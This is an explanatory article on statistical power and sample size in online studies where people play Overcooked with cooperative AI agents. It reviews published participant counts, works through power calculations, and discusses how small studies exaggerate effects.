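# Statistical power and sample size in online human studies of cooperative AI agents

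## What these studies compare and what statistical power means

A cooperative agent is an AI player trained to share a task and a score with a partner. Researchers have developed several methods for training these agents, mostly aiming for zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner the agent has never played with before. To find out which method does this best, research groups pay people to play short games online with agents trained by each method, then compare the scores.

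Scores differ from person to person and from game to game, so some gap between two methods will show up even when neither is better. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a stated size exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the difference, and falls as scores vary more.

### The cooking task

Most of these studies use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* because they wanted a task in which two players would find it hard to coordinate. A person and an agent each control one of two cooks in a small kitchen laid out on a grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which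 earns the pair 20 points. Then they start again. At each time step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

An episode is one game of fixed length, and it yields one score. Each delivery earns 20 points, so every score is a multiple of 20. Many studies use 60-second episodes, but the number of steps in them varies. Carroll and colleagues used 400, while *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) used 300 and also replaced the onions with tomatoes. Raw scores from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing their agents.

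A layout is one kitchen map. The five that Carroll and colleagues drew have become standard, and they differ a good deal in how much the partner matters. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training ten agents separately with the same method, then having each agent play with a copy of itself and with the other nine.

| Layout | What makes it hard | Score with its own copy | Score with a separately trained agent |
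|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One tight shared space, where the cooks easily block each other | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, each better placed for a different part of the job | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop; both cooks must circle in the same direction | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Ingredients and dishes in one room, pots and serving area in the other, so neither cook can finish a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
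| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long counter; passing food across it beats carrying it round | 163 | 59 |

Swapping the partner barely changes the score in the top two rows but lowers it by almost two thirds in Counter Circuit. People are a harder test than other agents, though. Gessler and colleagues found that even in Cramped Room, when a person leaves plates on several counters, trained agents may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. They traced most of the losses in the table to situations of this kind, which the agent had never seen in training. When they started training episodes from a wider range of situations, the gap in Forced Coordination shrank from 61 points to 8. They concluded that the original layouts are unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. This objection concerns what a difference in score means, so it applies to studies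 with many participants as much as to small ones.

### The training methods

Four kinds of training recur in this literature. In self-play, an agent practises only with copies of itself. In population training, several agents learn together by playing in changing pairs. In training against a behaviour-cloned human, a model learns to copy people's moves from recordings of their play, and the agent then practises with that model. In training against a diverse partner population, the agent practises with many fixed partners that have different habits and levels of skill. Strouse and colleagues introduced a version of this called Fictitious Co-Play, in which the partners are 32 self-play agents, each saved at the beginning, middle and end of its own training.

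Each of these procedures starts from random numbers set by a training seed, and the same method produces agents with different habits from different seeds. For example, one agent may always circle the kitchen clockwise and another anticlockwise. To draw conclusions about a method, researchers have to sample agents trained from different seeds as well as people.

### What a participant does

Participants usually come from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, or from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. Strouse and colleagues accepted Prolific users who lived in the United States, had at least 20 approved studies and had an approval rate of 95% or more. Participants read instructions and cooked a practice soup alone. They then played a one-minute episode with "Partner A" and another with "Partner B", and marked on a five-point scale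 which partner they preferred. They repeated this until they had played 20 episodes, four on each layout. The session took 31 minutes on average and paid $4.00 plus ten cents for every dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 dishes, which is between three and four per episode.

Participants had a similar experience in a more recent study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Each participant played a tutorial round and was then randomly assigned one of two layouts. They played one 200-step episode with an agent from each of six training methods, in random order. After each episode, they rated seven statements from 1 to 5, including whether the agent had got in the way or had been frustrating. The median session lasted 34 minutes and paid $11.

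Players are not told which method controls which partner, so their expectations about the methods don't affect their ratings. In *CooT* (2025), the agents differed on screen only in colour, and participants ranked them after each round. The order of partners is random because players improve with practice, and a fixed order would always pair the last method with players at their most experienced. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), participants' scores rose during the session, and about half of the participants called themselves novices at Overcooked.

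In the studies by Strouse, Zhang and Liang, each participant played with agents from every method (a within-participant design). Carroll and colleagues used a between-participant design, in which each person played with only one kind of agent. The choice of design greatly affects how many people a study needs.

### Why simulated partners are not enough

All this takes money and weeks of work. A cheap alternative is a human proxy, a model trained to imitate human play and used in place of people, which can play any number of episodes. Researchers use such models, often alongside the human test, as Zhang and colleagues and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) did. Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners to choose which agents to test with people, which seems a sensible way to divide the work.

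The proxy is weaker as a final test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares the paths that learned human models and real players take through three of the kitchens, and the models covered only part of what people do. Some training methods can also inflate an agent's score with a proxy. An agent trained with one imitation of a human will tend to do well with another built from similar data, whether or not it works well with real people. Liang and colleagues saw this in their results. Their best method had no great advantage over training with a behaviour-cloned human when both were tested with a proxy, but it scored 91 points to the other's 54 when they were tested with people on Counter Circuit.

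Simulation can also overstate the difference between agents. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with a human model had a clear advantage when the partner was a proxy, and a weaker one when the partner was a person. They guessed that people work out an agent's rigid habits and adapt to them, which the proxy could not do. Researchers who plan a human study from the differences seen in simulation may therefore expect too large an effect.

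A proxy also can't rate its partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play across a huge number of generated kitchens. With human partners, these agents scored lower than agents from an established method trained on the test layouts, but they bumped into their partners less often and people rated them higher. Which method is best then depends on whether the study set out to compare scores or ratings, and the two comparisons may need different numbers of people.

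### Measuring a difference and its uncertainty

Suppose a study compares two methods, A and B, using a separate group of n people for each and recording one score per person. The mean difference is the average score in one group minus the average in the other. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). If most people score between 20 and 100 points around an average of 60, the standard deviation is about 40.

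The standard error measures how much a group's average would vary if the researchers repeated the whole study many times with new people. It is the standard deviation of those averages, and for n independent people it equals the standard deviation of individual scores divided by the square root of n. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 8 points for a group of 25 and 4 points for a group of 100. Adding participants makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the spread of individual scores.

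Published tables use the same ± sign for standard deviations and standard errors, so it helps to check which one is meant. Strouse and colleagues report standard deviations across five training seeds for their simulation results, while Liang and colleagues report standard errors for their human scores.

The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In a study by Liang and colleagues, agents trained against one kind of diverse partner population scored 76.19 ± 1.89 with people on Counter Circuit. Adding the paper's new technique to the same population brought the score to 81.10 ± 2.03. The difference is 4.91 points, about a quarter of a soup. If the printed errors are accurate and the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(1.89² + 2.03²), or 2.77 points, so the difference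 is 1.77 times its standard error.

Whether that counts as a finding depends on the significance level, which is the probability, fixed in advance, of declaring a difference when the two methods are equal. At the usual level of 5%, the observed difference must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, because equal methods would produce a difference that large in only 5% of studies. The 4.91-point difference is smaller than that. Liang and colleagues' own test, which corrects for the number of comparisons they made, gave a p-value of 0.639. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equal. The same technique gained 24 points on the study's other layout, which is far more than 1.96 standard errors. On Counter Circuit, the data are compatible with a gain of ten points or with no gain.

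The last quantity is the standardized effect, d, which is the mean difference divided by a stated standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, a gap of one soup (20 points) is an effect of 0.5. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* repeats the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, though these labels have no special authority in a cooking game.

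### The basic formula

The number of participants follows from these definitions in a few steps. Call the true difference between the methods Δ and the standard deviation of individual scores σ, and assume σ is the same in both groups. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

σ × √(2/n)

The study will report a significant difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. (A significant gap in the wrong direction is also possible, but so unlikely here that the formula ignores it.) Over imagined repetitions of the study, the observed gap scatters around Δ in a bell curve. For 80% power, 80% of that curve has to lie above the bar. In any bell curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.842 standard deviations below the centre. So Δ must sit 0.842 standard errors higher than the bar, which is itself 1.96 standard errors above zero:

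Δ = (1.96 + 0.842) × σ × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides, solving for n and writing d for Δ/σ gives

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

The two numbers in the bracket are the z-values for significance and power. *Statistical primer* gives the same formula and a short table of these values. For 90% power, 0.842 becomes 1.282. At 5% significance and 80% power, the squared bracket is 7.85, so the formula simplifies to 15.7 divided by d squared.

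| Standardized effect | Gap in points if the standard deviation is 40 | People per group | People in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 393 | 786 |

These figures are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known, while a real study has to estimate it from its own scores. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the exact answer for an effect of 0.5 as 64 per group. The correction matters most in small samples, and *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* recommends the exact method, based on the t-distribution, below about 30 per group. For an effect of 0.8, that method gives 26 per group instead of 25. Leaving out the formula's leading 2, which is there because both averages are uncertain, causes a larger error. *The experimental design of postmortem studies*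 omits it from the formula for two independent groups, and anyone who copied that version would recruit half the people they need.

Halving the effect size d quadruples the required sample because d is squared in the formula. Detecting an effect half as large with the same confidence requires half the standard error, and the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. An effect of 0.8 needs 25 people per group, while an effect of 0.4 needs 99. Overestimating the effect when planning a study can therefore leave it with far too few participants.

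The same formula can also give the power for a chosen sample size. Suppose a research group recruits 20 people per method and the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, which is one soup if the standard deviation is 40. The standard error of the difference is then 0.32 standard deviations, so an observed effect must exceed 0.62 to be significant, and the power is about 35%. About two in three such studies would miss the difference. The rest would all overstate it, because their observed effects would be above 0.62 when the true effect is 0.5.

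Everything so far assumes separate groups and a single score from each person, but most of the studies described above have neither. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, illustrates how much the design can change the required sample size. For an effect of 0.4, which he considers a good first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology, a simple comparison in which every participant is tested in both conditions needs a little over 50 people. The two-group formula gives 99 per group, or 198 in total.

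## How many participants published studies have used

Studies of cooperative agents have used as few as 15 people and as many as 145, falling on both sides of Brysbaert's figure of about 50. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 15 people to test an agent that estimates its partner's skill and adjusts to it. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected usable data from 145 people, each of whom played with seven agents.

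Two other studies from 2023 fall between them in size. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, paid 25 people on Prolific to play with four agents, including CoMeDi, which the researchers had trained with partners that follow deliberately incompatible routines. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, had 130 students play with the researchers' own agent, COLE, and with one of four other agents.

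| Study | Year | Participants | What people played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 2019 | 60 crowdworkers | One kind of agent per person |
| Strouse and colleagues | 2021 | 114 crowdworkers | 20 one-minute episodes, four on each of five layouts |
| Lou and colleagues | 2023 | 15 people | Two agents, in one-minute episodes |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 2023 | 25 crowdworkers | Four agents on two layouts, two 40-second episodes of each combination |
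| Li and colleagues | 2023 | 130 students | Two agents on five layouts, one one-minute episode of each combination |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 145 people from a university platform | Seven agents on two layouts, one episode of about a minute for each combination |
| Liang and colleagues | 2024 | 80 crowdworkers | Agents from every method |
| *CooT* | 2025 | 36 people | Four agents on one layout, eight 40-second episodes with each |
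| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 2026 | 40 people | One-minute episodes on five layouts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 73 crowdworkers | Six agents on one of two layouts, one 200-step episode with each |

The median number of participants in these ten studies is between 60 and 73. The studies are not a random sample of the field, so another selection would give a somewhat different median. Participant numbers in these studies did not grow over time. Carroll and colleagues had 60 participants in 2019, and the three most recent studies had 36, 40 and 73.

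### How much play lies behind each comparison

Many studies divide participants among agents or layouts, so the total number of participants can overstate the sample size for a single result. Only about 36 of Zhang and colleagues' participants tested the agents on each layout, and any comparison between two of Carroll and colleagues' agents used only some of the 60 participants.

The division of participants among agents matters most in the study by Li and colleagues. All 130 students played with COLE, but only about 32 played with each of the four rival agents. A comparison between COLE and one rival therefore uses about 32 people who played with both, while a comparison between two rivals uses two separate groups of about 32.

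Episodes also differ in length and number. Four of the studies report enough detail to work out how much play each agent had on each layout:

| Study | People | Episodes | Minutes of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CooT* | 36 | 288 | 192 |
| Wang and colleagues | 145 | 145 | about 145 |
| Li and colleagues, COLE | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | 50 | 33 |
| Li and colleagues, each rival | about 32 | about 32 | about 32 |

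The study with 36 people has more play per agent than the one with 145. It repeated episodes because the *CooT* agent uses its recent episodes with a partner to choose its actions, and the researchers needed to see how it played after several games with the same person. Eight episodes also measure each person's results more precisely than one does. But the results still come from only 36 people, so they can't show how well the agent would play with a wider range of people.

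### When a small sample is enough

A small sample can be enough to detect a large difference. In the Coordination Ring layout, Sarkar and colleagues counted an average of 3.68 dishes per episode with CoMeDi and at most 2.48 with each of the other three agents. They compared the agents with paired t-tests, which use each person's own difference between two agents, and the p-values were below 0.001. With the study's 25 participants, a p-value that low requires an average difference of at least three quarters of the standard deviation of those personal differences, which is a large effect.

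*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* used 40 participants and reports a p-value below 0.001 for scores. The researchers also counted collisions and asked participants how smoothly the cooperation had gone. For both measures, they found p-values below 0.01 with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the within-person differences by size instead of averaging them. They drew the agents for each method from five training seeds, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

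In *CooT*, 18 of the 36 participants chose the new agent as the best of four. Random choices would have given an expected count of 9, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so 18 is about 3.5 standard deviations above chance.

### When the best rival is close

The hardest comparison in several of these studies is with MEP (maximum entropy population-based training), an older method that trains an agent against a diverse population of partners. In *CooT*, 18 of the 36 participants chose the new agent as the best and 8 chose MEP. If those 26 people had each tossed a coin to choose between the two, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time. So the evidence that people prefer the new agent to MEP is much weaker than the evidence that they don't choose at random among all four agents.

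The scores are harder to judge because the caption of the results table doesn't say what the ± means. The new agent averaged 63.5 ± 9.5 points and MEP averaged 53.0 ± 5.1. If the ± figures are standard errors and we treat the two averages as independent, the difference of 10.5 points is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. If they are standard deviations across the 36 people, the difference is almost six standard errors. Everyone played with both agents, so an analysis of each person's own difference in score would settle the matter.

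Li and colleagues asked students to compare COLE with the rival they had met, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a complete preference for COLE. Against MEP, the average was 0.60 for how fluently the agent cooperated, 0.61 for how well the student understood it and 0.68 for which agent the student preferred. They report no significance test for these averages. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible on such a scale, the standard error with 32 people would be about 0.05. The result for preference would then be more than three standard errors above 0.5, while the result for fluency would fall just short of significance.

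In Coordination Ring, people scored slightly lower with COLE than with MEP. Li and colleagues looked at recordings and found that MEP always circled the kitchen anticlockwise, so people could easily learn to work around it. This explanation is sensible if the gap is real, but only about 32 students had played with MEP, and a small gap can appear by chance. It would have been better to test the difference before explaining it.

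Lou and colleagues tested only their own agent and MEP with their 15 players. For the other methods, they reused human scores from an earlier paper, on the grounds that the test procedure was the same. This saved recruiting and paying more people, but the scores came from different groups of players. If one group was more skilled, the agents it played with would look better. Having every participant play with every agent avoids this problem, because each person's skill then affects all the agents' scores.

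Even a study with 145 participants can leave a close comparison unresolved if its results don't include a measure of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tested whether a set of simulated partners would rank training methods in the same order as people did. In Counter Circuit, the two rankings of five methods matched exactly, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. In Coordination Ring, only the second and third places were swapped. The simulation might be at fault, or the two methods might be so close that another 145 people would have reversed their order. A ranking alone can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show whether the methods were one point apart or 50.

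### Crowdworkers, students and people in the room

The five groups of crowdworkers in the table range from 25 to 114 people, with a median of 73. The two groups recruited through universities are larger, at 130 and 145. Those two studies share some researchers, and Wang and colleagues built their experiment on software that Li and colleagues wrote. *CooT* built on Wang and colleagues' version but recruited only 36 people. Sample size seems to have depended more on local circumstances than on the earlier studies.

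A large sample of students gives a more precise estimate, but for a narrower population. Wang and colleagues' participants were all between 18 and 35, and 70 of the 145 had played the commercial version of Overcooked. Among Li and colleagues' students, 70 of the 130 had never played it and only 7 called themselves experts. Neither study provides much evidence about how older people would cooperate with these agents, and recruiting more students from the same university would not change that.

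In-person studies are harder to run with many participants. To compare their agents with a skilled human partner, Sarkar and colleagues had one expert play in person with eight people who were not part of the Prolific group. These pairs averaged 3.25 dishes in Coordination Ring, compared with 3.68 when CoMeDi played with the Prolific participants (p = 0.045). The researchers concluded that CoMeDi had surpassed human-level performance.

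Eight people and one expert are a small basis for that conclusion. The eight had already played with all the AI agents, so they had more practice, and the 25 on Prolific may have differed from them in skill. More importantly, "human-level" here means the level of one person. Another expert might have scored higher or lower, and adding more participants would not show by how much. The result was stronger in the Cramped Room layout, where the p-value was below 0.0001, but it involved the same expert.

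### Why custom is a poor guide

Researchers often choose a sample size by looking at similar papers. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined this practice by reviewing every paper from the 2014 edition of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 916,000, and the most common was 12. Compared with 12, even the smallest study of cooperative agents in the table looks normal.

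Published sample sizes are a useful guide to how many participants other groups have managed to recruit and what reviewers are likely to accept, but the right number depends on the question. A dozen people may be enough to discover that players can't find the button that picks up an onion, since such a serious problem will soon be obvious. To estimate a difference of half a soup between two agents, researchers need enough people to average out the variation in participants' scores.

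The numbers in the table show how much this matters. Suppose the true effect is 0.4, measured against the standard deviation of each person's own difference between two agents, and everyone plays with both. The exact paired test then has the following power:

| Participants | Power to detect an effect of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 30% |
| 25 | 48% |
| 40 | 69% |
| 145 | over 99% |

All four sample sizes come from published work on the same kind of agent. Studies with the smallest sample would miss an effect of this size more than two thirds of the time, while studies with the largest would almost always detect it. If the true effect were 0.8, studies with the smaller samples would detect it much more often, so whether a study was large enough depends on the effect size as well as the number of participants.

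A whole field can also get used to samples that are too small. In their 2020 paper *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Dallas Card and colleagues found that the most typical design for studies in which people rate a language model's output would have too little power to detect the small differences between models that researchers often study. Studies of cooperative agents face a similar problem as methods improve. An early study could compare a new agent with one that stood in a corner, but a new method now has to beat strong agents, so the gaps are likely to be smaller.

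Researchers who copy earlier sample sizes may also not notice if those samples were too small. Journals and conferences tend to publish significant results, and those from small studies tend to overstate the effect. Studies that missed a real difference are less likely to be published. Someone who reads the published papers will therefore see small samples and large effects, and may conclude that small samples are enough.

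A study is easier to judge when researchers explain why they chose their sample size. Sarkar and colleagues describe pay, recruitment and instructions in detail but give no power calculation for their 25 participants. They also report no correction for multiple comparisons. Wang and colleagues describe how they recruited people, as do Li and colleagues, but neither group explains its sample size.

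### What another participant costs

The samples are small even though paying participants is fairly cheap. Sarkar and colleagues paid each of their 25 participants $10.33 for about 40 minutes, or about $258 in total. At about $11 per person, Zhang and colleagues spent roughly $800 on 73 people, and Strouse and colleagues spent about $1,200 on 114.

The university studies cost similar amounts. Wang and colleagues paid each participant 58.79 yuan for about half an hour, which is about $8 per person and $1,200 in all at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Li and colleagues paid each student 50 yuan for 15 to 20 minutes, plus 5 yuan for each layout on which the student reached a target score.

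Increasing a sample from 40 participants to 100 would cost an extra $630 at about $10.50 per person, before the recruitment platform's fee. This is a modest sum for a research group that has already trained several kinds of agent, so money alone doesn't explain most of the small samples. It matters more to a student without a grant.

Much of the payment to participants covers time outside scored episodes. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, the 16 scored episodes of 40 seconds took up less than 11 minutes of the 40-minute session. Participants also read instructions, played alone and filled in a survey about each agent on each layout. At the study's hourly rate, another 40-second episode would have cost about 17 cents, while another participant cost over $10, which makes it tempting to add episodes instead of people.

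Testing more agents per participant also makes the session longer. *CooT* limited its study to four agents to avoid tiring people, and the session still took about 30 minutes. With seven agents and the same eight episodes per agent, gameplay alone would have taken over 37 minutes.

Ethics review can limit the sample too. A university board usually has to approve a study before recruitment begins, and the application often states how many people will take part. Researchers who ask for 40 participants and later find they need 100 may have to apply again. Doing a power calculation before applying avoids this delay.

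The software can be a more serious obstacle. On the platform that Li and colleagues built, each player's browser sends the game state and the latest key presses to a server at every frame, and the server works out the agent's move and sends back the new state. If too many people play at once, the server may slow down, and a delay of a fraction of a second can spoil a game that depends on timing. Researchers can spread sessions over several days or pay for more servers.

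Sarkar and colleagues avoided the delay by running the agents on the participants' own computers, so the sample could include people in different countries without making them wait for a distant server. However, the game could use up to 2 GB of memory, so participants needed a computer with at least 8 GB, which excluded people with older computers.

These constraints can justify a small study, but they don't increase its power. A group that can recruit only a fixed number of people can get more precise results by making fewer comparisons. If Li and colleagues had compared COLE with MEP alone, all 130 students would have played with both agents, instead of about 32. This would have halved the standard error of that comparison, but the study would not have compared COLE with the other three rivals.

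## Choosing the difference the study should detect

Every power calculation needs a target difference, the gap between two methods that the researchers want a good chance of detecting. This choice largely determines the cost of the study, because halving the target quadruples the required sample size. Researchers can set the target by deciding how small a gap would still matter, by taking an estimate from earlier studies with people, or by running a pilot, a small trial version of the study.

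### The smallest difference of interest

The smallest difference of interest is the smallest gap between methods that would matter to whoever is comparing them. In Overcooked, the natural unit is soups per episode. A research group might decide that a new training method is worth adopting if it adds an average of half a soup, or 10 points, per episode. The group would then plan to detect a 10-point difference, regardless of the effects reported in other studies.

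In *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, Lakens considers this the strongest basis for a sample size. Nobody knows the true effect in advance, so a study planned around an expected effect may have too little power to detect the real one. A study with 90% power to detect a difference of half a soup has at most a 10% chance of missing a true difference of that size or larger.

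Medical researchers have thought about this choice for longer than AI researchers. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, distinguishes the effect a trial may find, which data can help estimate, from the effect worth finding, which is a matter of judgement. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, describe ways to make that judgement less arbitrary, including asking the people affected and anchoring the measure to something easier to interpret. In a cooking study, for example, participants could say which of two partners they preferred, and the researchers could look for the score gap at which most people start to favour the higher-scoring one.

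Cook and colleagues treat a standardized effect chosen by convention, such as a "medium" 0.5, as a last resort. Such an effect doesn't specify how large a difference in score the researchers want to detect. An effect of 0.5 is 20 points, or one soup, if scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, but 10 points, or half a soup, if the standard deviation is 20.

The smallest difference of interest also depends on how else the methods differ. Zhang and colleagues trained most of the rival methods separately on each test layout, while their own agent trained in generated kitchens and never saw the five test layouts. Equal performance would have been useful, because one agent could replace five. To support that claim, the study has to show that any loss in performance is too small to matter, which calls for an equivalence test.

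Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, object to basing power on the smallest difference that matters to someone, because it may be far larger than any real difference. In their example, a study of whether attractive parents have more daughters, earlier research on births led them to expect a difference of less than 0.3 percentage points. Even if someone cared only about a difference of 5 points, the power to detect it would be irrelevant, because a difference that large is unlikely to exist.

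The same thing could happen in the kitchen if a group decides that only a difference of at least two soups per episode matters. With a standard deviation of two soups, the basic formula gives a sample of just 16 people per method. If the methods really differ by half a soup, this study has about an 11% chance of a significant result, and any such result will greatly overestimate the difference. The group could defend its design by saying that it never cared about half a soup, but then it should not report a significant result as a good estimate of the difference. The target difference needs to be plausible as well as important, and earlier human studies are the best check on its plausibility.

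### What the Fictitious Co-Play study found

The human study by Strouse and colleagues is a good source because it was large and they reported their test statistics in detail. They compared Fictitious Co-Play with self-play, population training, training against a behaviour-cloned human, and a reduced version of Fictitious Co-Play that left out partners saved before training finished. On each of the five layouts, every participant played one episode with each of four agents, drawn at random from these five methods. The 114 participants each played 20 one-minute episodes, for a total of 2,280 episodes, or an average of 456 per method.

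The main analysis was a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the methods' average scores while accounting for some people scoring higher than others with every partner. The four methods form six pairs, so the analysis included Tukey's adjustment for multiple comparisons. This raises the t-value (the difference between two averages divided by its standard error) needed for significance from 1.96 to about 2.57.

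Strouse and colleagues report t-values but not standardized effects. Readers can calculate the effects from the t-values and the degrees of freedom, which are the number of scores left over after the analysis has estimated its averages. The main comparisons have 1,707 degrees of freedom. If each of the 114 participants contributed 16 episodes across the four main methods, there were 1,824 scores. Subtracting 114 for the participants' own levels and 3 for the differences among the methods leaves the reported 1,707. Each method therefore had 456 episodes.

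The analysis calculated each t-value as the gap divided by s × √(2/456), where s is the standard deviation of a single episode's score after allowing for the person and the method. Turning this round gives

standardized effect = t × √(2/456) = t × 0.066

| Comparison | t for score | Standardized effect on score | t for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play over self-play | 12.3 | 0.81 | 4.9 |
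| Fictitious Co-Play over population training | 8.2 | 0.54 | 2.5 |
| Fictitious Co-Play over behaviour cloning | 7.8 | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play over its reduced version | 14.4 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Behaviour cloning over self-play | 4.5 | 0.30 | not given |

"Behaviour cloning" here means the agent trained with a behaviour-cloned human. The t-values are also consistent with each other, since Fictitious Co-Play's lead over behaviour cloning (7.8) and behaviour cloning's lead over self-play (4.5) add up to Fictitious Co-Play's lead over self-play (12.3). The comparison with the reduced version comes from a separate analysis with 797 degrees of freedom, which again implies 456 episodes per method.

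These effects are easy to misuse because they depend on s. The analysis did not adjust for layout, so s includes the difference between easy and hard kitchens. In a study with a single layout, s would probably be smaller, and the same gap in soups would give a larger standardized effect. Also, s measures the variation between single episodes. A person's average over several episodes varies less than a single episode does, so someone who plans to analyse averages can't simply enter 0.52 into the formula.

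For scale, the average bonus was equivalent to about 3.4 soups per episode. If s was two soups, Fictitious Co-Play led behaviour cloning by about one soup per episode, and behaviour cloning led self-play by about 0.6. A target of half a soup would then be an effect of 0.25, slightly below the smallest significant gap in the table, which would make it demanding but realistic.

### When the main outcome is liking

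The preference results are much weaker than the score results, partly because there were fewer data. Participants stated a preference once every two episodes, which gives 1,140 judgements over ten pairs of methods, or about 114 per pair. With a quarter as many data, the t-value for the score comparison with behaviour cloning would halve to about 3.9, but the t-value for the preference comparison was only 2.0. For self-play, the corresponding figures are 6.2 and 4.9. So preferences separated the agents less clearly than scores did, even after allowing for the smaller number of judgements.

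Dividing a preference t-value by the square root of 114 gives a rough effect size in standard deviations of single judgements. The effect is 0.46 for preferring Fictitious Co-Play to self-play and 0.19 for preferring it to behaviour cloning. An effect of 0.19 is roughly equivalent to 60 of every 100 people choosing one partner over the other.

If that estimate were exactly right, a repeat of the study with another 114 people would have only about an even chance of finding a significant preference for Fictitious Co-Play over behaviour cloning. The sample was barely large enough to detect this preference, although it was ample for detecting differences in scores. The p-value of 0.047 for the preference comparison also matches its t-value with no adjustment for the other preference tests.

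Researchers can't use a target difference in scores as a substitute for one in liking. Participants scored about the same with behaviour cloning as with population training, yet they clearly preferred behaviour cloning (t = 3.1). On the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, they sometimes preferred other agents to Fictitious Co-Play. Their comments suggest a reason for the mismatch. Some described partners that failed to adapt to them or got stuck until they moved out of the way, which can be irritating even when the score is good. A study whose main outcome is liking therefore needs its own smallest difference of interest, and a 60–40 split in choices is easier to discuss than a fraction of a point on a five-point scale.

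### Why published effects run high

Published effects from small studies tend to be too large, which makes them risky targets even though they are specific and come from real people. Gelman and Carlin measure this overestimation with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect.

Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.25. Two separate groups of 32 people with one score each would give this standard error, and Li and colleagues had groups of about that size for each rival agent. The steps are as follows:

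1. To be significant, an estimate must exceed 1.96 × 0.25, or 0.49.
2. The true effect is 1.2 standard errors above zero, so this threshold is 0.76 standard errors above the true effect.
3. About 22% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the power is about 22%.
4. The average of the significant estimates is 0.63, so the exaggeration ratio is 2.1.

In this study, an estimate equal to the true effect would not be statistically significant. Every significant estimate in the right direction exaggerates the effect by at least 60%, even when the researchers are honest and make no mistakes.

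The error then spreads to later studies. A second group that reads about an effect of 0.63 and uses the basic formula will recruit 40 people per method and expect 80% power. If the true effect is 0.3, the study will have about 27% power, and the group would have needed 175 people per method to reach 80%. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, criticises this practice in replications. Researchers who take a published effect of 0.73 at face value may believe they have 90% power when they have much less.

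Exaggeration is mild in well-powered studies, and Gelman and Carlin calculate an average overestimate of 12% when power is 80%. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power is below about 50%, and below about 10% a significant result may well have the wrong sign. One of their examples is a study that found a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Voting intentions change so little during a campaign that they considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference was 2 points, the study's power was 6%, significant estimates would be almost ten times too large on average, and about a quarter of them would have the wrong sign.

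By this standard, the score effects from Strouse and colleagues look fairly safe. With Tukey's adjustment, an effect of about 0.17 would have been significant, and the lead over behaviour cloning was three times that. The preference result for the same comparison only just reached significance, so the true preference is quite likely smaller than the estimate. The t-values for score may be somewhat too large, because the analysis assumed that the gap between methods was the same for every person.

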